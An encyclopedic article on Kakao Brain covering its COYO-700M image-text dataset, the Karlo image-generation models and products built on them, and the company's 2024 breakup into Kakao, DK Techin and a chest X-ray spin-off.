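Kakao Brain had trained both models on public datasets compiled by others. On 31 August 2022 it released a much larger dataset of its own, COYO-700M. It contains 747 million links to web images, each paired with its English alt text, the description a web page provides for people who use screen readers.

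The raw material was about 10 billion pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, gathered between October 2020 and August 2021. Kakao Brain's *Dataset Card for COYO-700M* lists the automatic filters that removed more than nine-tenths of them:

- **Images:** Kakao Brain dropped files under 5 KB, images with a side shorter than 200 pixels, and images more than three times as long as they were wide.
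- **Text:** It kept English texts of 3 to 256 words that contained a noun, and dropped any text that appeared more than ten times, such as "picture of".
- **Duplicates:** It removed repeated pairs, along with images found in public datasets such as ImageNet and MS-COCO. Models trained on COYO would otherwise have seen the answers to common tests.
- **Safety:** Two programs scored each image from 0 to 1 for sexual content, and Kakao Brain removed it if either score was above 0.5. It also removed texts containing words from three lists of obscenities.

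The safety filters were fairly crude. No person checked the images, and none of the listed image filters detects violence or hateful symbols. Byeon conceded that unsuitable material probably remained. Kakao Brain published the two safety scores with each link so that users can set a stricter limit. It holds users fully responsible for any harm, recommends the dataset for research only, and advises against building commercial products on it without further cleaning. The dataset card defers discussion of social impact, bias and other limitations to a paper "to be released soon".

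COYO's Creative Commons licence permits commercial use but does not cover the images and texts themselves, which remain under their owners' terms.

COYO has only 37% of the 2 billion pairs that Kim Il-doo announced in December 2021. In *Kakao Brain Opens 'Koyo', Large-Scale AI Development Resource, to External Companies*, Kang calls it the largest such dataset in Korea. Kakao Brain's dataset card does not mention the earlier figure. The 2 billion pairs may have been counted before final filtering, or the company may have withheld some data, since Kim had also mentioned a partial release.

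To check the quality of the data, Kakao Brain rebuilt ALIGN, a Google model similar to CLIP. Google had trained it on 1.8 billion pairs that it never released. Kakao Brain's *COYO-ALIGN* compares versions of the same size:

| Test | Google's ALIGN, 1.8 billion pairs | COYO-ALIGN, 747 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, correct labels (%) | 69.3 | 68.6 |
| MS-COCO, right caption found for an image (%) | 55.4 | 61.2 |
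| MS-COCO, right image found for a caption (%) | 41.7 | 43.1 |

With less than half the data, Kakao Brain came close to Google's result on ImageNet and beat it on MS-COCO. Better code is probably not the reason, because when both companies trained a small version of the model on CC3M, Kakao Brain's scored lower on all three tests (46.2 against 48.9 on ImageNet), although only 86% of that dataset was still online when Kakao Brain used it. COYO therefore seems to have been about as useful per pair as Google's private data, and possibly more so. Kakao Brain did not try to match Google's largest ALIGN model, which scored 76.4 on ImageNet.

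Byeon labels the ImageNet figures "zero-shot", meaning that the model chooses a label without seeing labelled examples. But Kakao Brain, in its documentation, describes a method that compares each picture with the most similar labelled ones. The documentation is probably right, because it includes instructions for running that test.

Other researchers also used COYO. GRIT's developers ask users of the dataset, which is behind Microsoft's multimodal model Kosmos-2 (2023), to cite COYO-700M as well, according to DagsHub. Kang reports that Kakao Brain had used COYO for RQ-Transformer, but the published list of that model's training data does not include it. Karlo was the first of the three image models that clearly used COYO.

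### Karlo

Kakao Brain released Karlo 1.0 on 1 December 2022, according to Choi's *Kakao Brain Unveils AI Artist 'Karlo 1.0' Model*. Karlo is based on unCLIP, the design of DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had published that April, rather than on RQ-Transformer. unCLIP uses diffusion, in which a model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears.

Kakao Brain's *Karlo-v1.0.alpha on COYO-100M and CC15M* describes how Karlo turns a caption into a picture:

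1. CLIP converts the caption into a list of numbers.
2. The prior, with 1 billion parameters, takes 25 steps to predict the list that CLIP would give to a matching picture.
3. The decoder, with 900 million parameters, uses that prediction to draw a picture of 64 × 64 pixels, in 50 steps or a faster 25.
4. The super-resolution module, with two parts of 700 million parameters each, enlarges the picture to 256 × 256 pixels in seven steps.

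Kakao Brain made two changes to OpenAI's design. In the decoder, it replaced a transformer that would have needed training with CLIP's existing text encoder. To enlarge images faster, it used an ordinary diffusion model for the first six steps and a separately trained module for the seventh, which restores fine detail. The module's training resembled VQGAN's, in which a second network is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones and so penalises blur. Kakao Brain calls the approach "very effective" but gives no comparison with a standard upscaler. Both changes made an existing design more efficient, so Karlo was less original than RQ-Transformer.

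Kakao Brain does not explain in the documentation why it changed its approach. One likely reason is that RQ-Transformer fills in a picture in a fixed order, which its developers had named as an obstacle to editing images. Kakao Brain wanted Karlo to repair parts of a picture and extend it beyond its edges.

The training data was 115 million pairs, with 100 million from a high-quality selection of COYO and the rest from CC3M and CC12M. Karlo scored 14.43 on MS-COCO with 50 decoder steps and 15.24 with 25, so the faster setting reduced quality only slightly. These scores are not directly comparable with those of the earlier models because the procedures differ. Kakao Brain also gives no figures for DALL-E 2 or Stable Diffusion, the open model released that August, so it is hard to tell how good Karlo was for its time.

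The licence was a bigger change. Kakao Brain had forbidden commercial use of KoGPT, minDALL-E and RQ-Transformer, but it released Karlo on the same terms as Stable Diffusion, which allow commercial use. The company strongly recommended adding a safety filter. Developers could run Karlo through Diffusers, a widely used software library, and at one point 38 demonstration apps on the model-sharing site Hugging Face used it, according to Kakao Brain's *Karlo v1 alpha*.

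### Products built on Karlo

Kakao Brain used Karlo in a product before releasing the model publicly. In October 2022 it launched B^DISCOVER, a mobile app for making and sharing pictures, according to the timeline in Kakao's *Is AI-generated Art a Creation?* (2023). The app was free and available worldwide, and it took prompts in English, Kang reports in *Kakao Brain Unveils ‘B^ DISCOVER’... Generates Images from Word Input*. Users could build a prompt step by step, browse other people's pictures and edit the prompts behind them.

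In its article, Kakao acknowledges that B^DISCOVER drew hands awkwardly and did poorly with requests for Joseon-era ink painting, because the web has few examples of it. Kakao also gives Karlo's size as 39 billion parameters, but the model's published parts add up to about 3.3 billion without CLIP. The figure appears to be a mistake for RQ-Transformer's 3.9 billion. By March 2023, B^DISCOVER could also make profile pictures from users' photographs.

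Kakao opened a public API for Karlo on 20 December 2022, for generating, varying and editing images (Kakao, 2022). The free allowance was at first 60 images a month, according to Kakao's *Changes on Operating Policy*.

Karlo 2.0 followed on 6 July 2023, trained on about 300 million pairs. KED Global's *Kakao Brain releases new AI artist Karlo 2.0* (2023) reports that the model drew a picture within three seconds and let users list things to leave out, and that Kakao Brain raised the free allowance from 500 to 600,000 images a month. The increase suggests that Kakao Brain cared more about attracting developers than about earning money from the API.

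KED Global also gives a maximum image size of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels. However, Kakao's instructions for developers give a limit of 640 pixels a side for version 2.0 and 1,280 for version 2.1, which Kakao introduced in February 2024. KED Global's figure may include enlargement after the image is generated.

Kakao Brain also used version 2.0 in a Karlo website, redesigned from a tool it had been testing since March 2023, according to Platum's *Kakao Brain Releases ‘Kalo’ Web Services on the basis of Kalo 2.0*. Its Karlo 100X programme offered selected startups access to the model, computing infrastructure and possible investment. One of them, Smoretalk, ran an image-making booth at a Seoul art fair that July, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Brain Supports Startups with AI Language Models*.

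None of these products lasted long under Kakao Brain. Kakao took over the model business, and by 3 June 2024 the Karlo website's privacy policy named Kakao as the provider (Kakao, 2024). Kakao shut down the Karlo and KoGPT APIs on 30 September 2024. Its notice to developers gives no reason and does not mention B^DISCOVER.

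## The 2024 transfer into Kakao and what followed

Kakao Brain was broken up in stages between May and October 2024. Kakao first took over the language and image model business, along with the staff who ran it, through a business transfer that left Kakao Brain in existence as a smaller company. Kakao Brain then prepared to spin off its healthcare unit, and another Kakao subsidiary, DK Techin, absorbed the rest. Only the absorption into DK Techin was legally a merger, although newspapers used the word for several of the stages.

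| Date in 2024 | Event | Effect on Kakao Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Reports of a staff meeting about joining Kakao's AI organisation | None yet |
| 2 May | Kakao's board approves the business transfer | Loses its language and image models |
| June | Kakao completes the transfer and sets up Kanana | Keeps only medical imaging |
| 19 June | Kim Il-doo leaves | Loses the chief executive of three years |
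| 23 August | Kakao Brain and DK Techin file their plans | Healthcare to become CXR Lab |
| 1 October | DK Techin absorbs Kakao Brain | Ceases to exist as a company |

### The business transfer

In early April, Kakao Brain's managers told staff at an internal meeting that they planned to combine the company with the AI organisation at Kakao's headquarters, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Reviews Merger with AI Development Subsidiary KakaoBrain*. Kakao had recently formed that organisation from teams across the company and had hired Lee Sang-ho, a former chief technology officer of SK Telecom, as chief AI officer. Publicly, Kakao confirmed only that it was reviewing various options and that its board would decide.

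On 2 May, the board approved the transfer of the language and image model businesses, which Kakao expected to finish by June, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao and Kakao Brain Merge Organizations to Accelerate AI Development*. The staff would continue to work on their existing models and on "lightweight" language models, small models cheap enough to run in everyday services. Maeil Business Newspaper's *Kakao to absorb AI subsidiary Kakao Brain* adds that only the organisation under the chief healthcare officer would remain at Kakao Brain.

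Neither newspaper gives a price or the number of staff who moved. Kakao's audited accounts for 2023 show that it owned all of Kakao Brain, so any payment stayed within the group and the price would not reveal much about the value of the models.

### Kanana and Kim Il-doo's departure

By 11 June Kakao had finished reorganising its AI staff and named the new organisation Kanana. It had two units, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Establishes AI Dedicated Team 'Kanana'*. Lee Sang-ho ran Kanana X, which developed services, and Kim Byung-hak ran Kanana Alpha, which built the models. Both gave up their previous posts.

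At Kakao Brain, Kim Byung-hak had been responsible for services and Kim Il-doo for large models. After the 2024 transfer into Kakao, Kim Byung-hak was responsible for the models, and Kim Il-doo led neither area.

Kim Il-doo left on 19 June, and some of Kakao Brain's developers reportedly left with him. In The Asia Business Daily's *'KoGPT' Developer Leaves Kakao*, a company official says Kim resigned to start his own business, and he founded one the following month. But another executive had just taken over the work he had led since 2021, which probably influenced his decision.

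The same article attributes his resignation to frequent changes of strategy and reports that "the CEO has changed five times" in three years. This must refer to Kakao, because the only change at Kakao Brain in that time was Kim Byung-hak's appointment. At least three people had served as Kakao's chief executive since the start of 2022: Namgoong Hoon, Hong Eun-taek and Chung Shin-a. The newspaper does not list the five changes and may be counting joint appointments and departures separately.

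### The healthcare unit

The unit that stayed behind, led by chief healthcare officer Woong Bae, was developing software to draft reports on chest X-rays. In 2022 it signed research agreements with six university hospitals and medical centres, including Ajou University Hospital and Ewha Medical Center, and promised a web service for researchers in the first half of 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Brain Collaborates with University Hospitals*. Bae said in KED Global's *Kakao Brain to unveil AI chest X-ray diagnosis service next year* (2022) that he aimed to obtain commercial licences in South Korea and Europe in the first half of 2024.

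The web service, KARA-CXR, opened in January 2024, at least six months late. Kakao Brain (2024) offered it for research use only. So when Kakao's board met in May, the unit had a working product but was still at the research stage.

In February 2024 the company also published a program that reads doctors' notes on X-rays and identifies which of 13 chest conditions they mention. Kakao Brain put its accuracy at 90.4%, compared with about 76% for competing technology, KED Global reported. The program does not look at the images, so this figure does not measure how well KARA-CXR reads an X-ray.

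A later study led by Eui Jin Hwang of Seoul National University Hospital is better evidence. It tested a version of KARA-CXR trained on 8.8 million chest X-ray reports from 42 institutions in South Korea and the United States. Seven chest radiologists independently judged whether each AI report was clinically acceptable, whereas researchers often compare AI reports with a reference report. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, the radiologists found the model's reports about as acceptable as those written by radiologists. This is a practical test, because a radiologist using the software would have to make the same judgement. But an acceptable report is not necessarily the best one possible, so the result does not mean that the software could replace a radiologist.

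Kakao Brain had also worked on predicting protein structures and discovering drugs, and its drug discovery team was still presenting plans in March 2023. The reports on the 2024 transfer do not mention this research. It did not obviously belong to the business Kakao bought, and Maeil Business Newspaper describes the unit that stayed as a medical imaging division. Kakao may have ended the work before the transfer or moved the researchers without announcing it.

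Kakao did not publicly explain why it left the X-ray unit out of the transfer. The most likely reason is that the software had no use in KakaoTalk. Its customers would be hospitals, which could not use it in routine care until it had medical licences. Kakao did not move the unit to its wholly owned health subsidiary, Kakao Healthcare, either. In August Chung announced that Kakao would treat businesses with little relevance to KakaoTalk or to AI as "non-core" and streamline them faster. The X-ray service was an AI business, so it did not clearly fit her definition, but it was far from the consumer services she wanted.

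On 23 August Kakao Brain disclosed that it would spin off the unit as a new company, CXR Lab ("CXR" is short for chest X-ray). By November Bae had founded a start-up, Soombit.AI, with staff from the unit. Its technology chief was Saehoon Kim, who had led the research on Karlo and its development into a product. Soombit.AI raised about 5 billion won ($3.6 million) from the venture capital firm Altos Ventures, according to The Asia Business Daily (*SumBit AI Secures 5 Billion KRW Seed Investment from Altos Ventures*).

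Wowtale (2024) reports that the shareholders of the start-up Soombit and of Kakao's chest X-ray subsidiary had agreed to merge the two companies. Wowtale calls the subsidiary KARA-CXR, which is the product's name, but it was almost certainly CXR Lab, the company planned for that business. AuntMinnie lists KARA-CXR as Soombit's software, so Soombit evidently took over the product. It is unclear whether Kakao received shares in return.

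Soombit continued the work with AIRead-CXR, which also drafts reports for radiologists, and planned to extend it to CT scans. Wowtale cites a study in which AI drafts cut the time radiologists spent on chest X-rays by 42% on average and improved the quality of their readings by 6%, but names neither the study nor the software. Saehoon Kim has since announced that AIRead-CXR performed "on par with radiologists" in a study with Seoul National University Hospital. This is the company's own summary of results for the group of cases in the study.

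### The merger with DK Techin

DK Techin had provided IT services to Kakao's companies since 2015 and later began selling to outside customers, including government bodies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DK Techin Decides to Absorb Kakao Enterprise Subsidiary KEP Through Merger*. Kakao Brain no longer had a research laboratory by then, though DK Techin would not have been an obvious home for one.

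Kakao's description of its corporate group as of 2 December 2024 confirms that DK Techin absorbed Kakao Brain. Earlier news reports disagreed on which company would absorb the other. Lee (2024), in *Kakao to merge dk techin and Kakao Brain*, wrote that DK Techin would become part of Kakao Brain. The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Accelerates 'Downsizing'... Merger of DK Techin and Kakao Brain* reported, based on DK Techin's regulatory filing of 23 August, that DK Techin would absorb Kakao Brain on 1 October.

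The Asia Business Daily also wrote that DK Techin would absorb the healthcare division after the spin-off. This is probably a mistake. A spin-off would have had little purpose if the same company was to absorb both parts, and Kakao still had a separate X-ray subsidiary to merge with Soombit that autumn.

DK Techin said the merger would make management more efficient and strengthen its business capabilities. Kakao later described the second aim as strengthening its AI capabilities, which is hard to believe because the staff who built the models had moved to Kakao in June. Efficiency is the more convincing reason, since Kakao was reducing the number of companies in its group. By Lee's count, that number fell from 138 at the start of the year to 123 in late August. Kakao counted 120 in December.

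### Why Kakao wound the company down

Kakao mainly argued that a single organisation could turn AI into services faster. Chung said in May that AI had passed "the stage of technology verification" and that practical use now mattered most. The argument made some sense because KakaoTalk's product teams worked at Kakao while the model builders worked at a subsidiary, so an AI feature for the messenger required the two companies to cooperate.

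But wanting a single organisation does not explain why Kakao put it at headquarters. In June 2023 Kakao was gathering the group's AI capabilities at Kakao Brain, and ten months later it was planning to move them to headquarters instead. This reversal supports the industry observers in The Asia Business Daily's article on Kim's resignation, who blamed changes of strategy and a shift of control from the subsidiaries to headquarters.

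The delays to KoGPT 2.0 had also weakened the case for a separate model company. By April the model was more than nine months past its original deadline, and Chung would not give a release date. She told reporters that many models were already available and that Kakao would concentrate on services. An industry insider quoted in Maeil Business Newspaper's *Kakao to merge with Kakao Brain to boost AI business* thought Kakao's leaders had decided it was better to improve KakaoTalk and find AI services that would earn money.

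The Asia Business Daily reported at the time that Kakao Brain had finished developing KoGPT 2.0 internally. If so, the final obstacle was commercial, because Kakao no longer saw much benefit in releasing the model. This is consistent with the company's earlier interest in adapting open-source models and is probably the most important part of the explanation. A subsidiary whose main task was to build Kakao's own large models made less sense once Kakao was willing to use other companies' models.

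Maeil Business Newspaper gives lower costs as one aim of the reorganisation, but Kakao's accounts do not show how much Kakao Brain was losing. They summarise the 2023 revenue and results of 11 major subsidiaries, which do not include Kakao Brain. Kakao's forecast for its new businesses that year combined AI with cloud computing and healthcare, so it does not give a separate figure for AI. Kakao Enterprise, the cloud subsidiary, lost 161.2 billion won in 2022 on revenue of 160.7 billion.

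The whole group was under pressure. It made a net loss of 1.82 trillion won in 2023, after a profit of 1.07 trillion in 2022. Audited operating profit fell 19% to 460.9 billion won, below the 501.9 billion The Korea Times (2024) reported from preliminary results. Among the major subsidiaries listed, the entertainment and games businesses had the largest losses, so Kakao Brain cannot have been the main cause.

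The transfer also did not save money by itself. Kakao's consolidated accounts already included all of Kakao Brain's costs, and the salaries and computing bills moved to the parent company. Any savings had to come from removing duplicate work or building smaller models. Kakao has not published an estimate of the savings from either.

Observers also pointed to the loss of senior staff, which began well before the transfer. The chief technology officer, Kim Kwang-seop, had left by August 2023. He had promised a new KoGPT by the end of that June, so his departure may have worsened the delays. Kim Il-doo and the developers who followed him left after Kakao had taken over the models, so their resignations were more likely a result of the reorganisation than a reason for it.

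### Where the senior staff went

Kim Il-doo founded OpenResearch in July 2024. Two months later it raised 10 billion won (about $7.5 million) in its first funding round, led by LB Investment and two Mirae Asset companies, KED Global reported. Wowtale (2024) reported that Unhyeok Baek, who had overseen KoGPT's development, joined OpenResearch.

OpenResearch set out to build a search service for office workers and other professionals. According to Wowtale, existing AI search engines write an answer from a small number of highly ranked web pages. OpenResearch wanted to spare users repeated searches and produce accurate answers and reports almost immediately. It planned a closed test by the end of the year. Later reports identify the company as the maker of the search service oo.ai. The two funding articles do not mention that name, but they describe the same kind of product.

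Kim Kwang-seop had already founded AiderX with Yoon Jisang, an engineer who had worked at Kakao and Google. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Startup AiderX Secures First Seed Investment from Altos Ventures* reports that they were developing a virtual assistant for everyday tasks and hoped to show a prototype by the end of 2023. Altos, a venture capital firm, did not disclose how much it invested. Just over a year later, it also backed Soombit, another start-up run by a former Kakao Brain executive.

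Of the executives who had presented Kakao Brain's plans in 2023, only Kim Byung-hak stayed to build models at Kakao. In October 2024, as head of Kanana Alpha, he presented Kakao's new range of models at its developer conference.

### Kakao's models after Kakao Brain

In October 2024, three weeks after closing the public KoGPT and Karlo APIs, Kakao announced Kanana as the brand for its AI models, services and internal AI teams. The models included three sizes of language model, called Flag, Essence and Nano, and others for images and speech. Kakao (2024) planned to use mainly Essence and Nano in its services. This continued the preference for cheaper models that Hong had expressed in 2023.

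The announcement does not mention KoGPT or Karlo, so it is unclear how much of their code or training data went into the new models. It also only modestly supports the argument that the reorganisation would speed up services. Kakao presented an AI assistant, also called Kanana, that could follow group conversations and remember what users had discussed. But more than four months after the transfer, Kakao had not released the assistant to the public and expected only to begin testing it among its own staff by the end of the year.

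On 4 February 2025 Kakao announced a partnership with OpenAI that let it use ChatGPT's technology in its new services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI partners with one of South Korea’s tech giants* (2025). The deal made Kakao a customer of OpenAI, although Kakao Brain had earlier presented KoGPT as a Korean counterpart to OpenAI's models. KakaoTalk users later gained access to ChatGPT inside the messenger.

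Kakao kept developing its own models, however. In February 2026 it was prioritising improvements to its language models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Posts Record Results with 8 Trillion Won in Revenue*. That August, The Korea Times still described Kanana models as central to the AI services in KakaoTalk and Kakao's other apps. Chung was directing investment towards consumer services such as AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, and away from large data centres.

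Kakao's planned split would put this work and KakaoTalk in a new company, KakaoAI. Shareholders are due to vote on the plan on 17 December 2026. 안 (2026), in *카카오, 2개 회사로 나뉜다…카카오AI-카카오X로 성장 재설계*, reports that KakaoAI would take over Kakao's AI technology and models and would also own DK Techin, the company that absorbed Kakao Brain.
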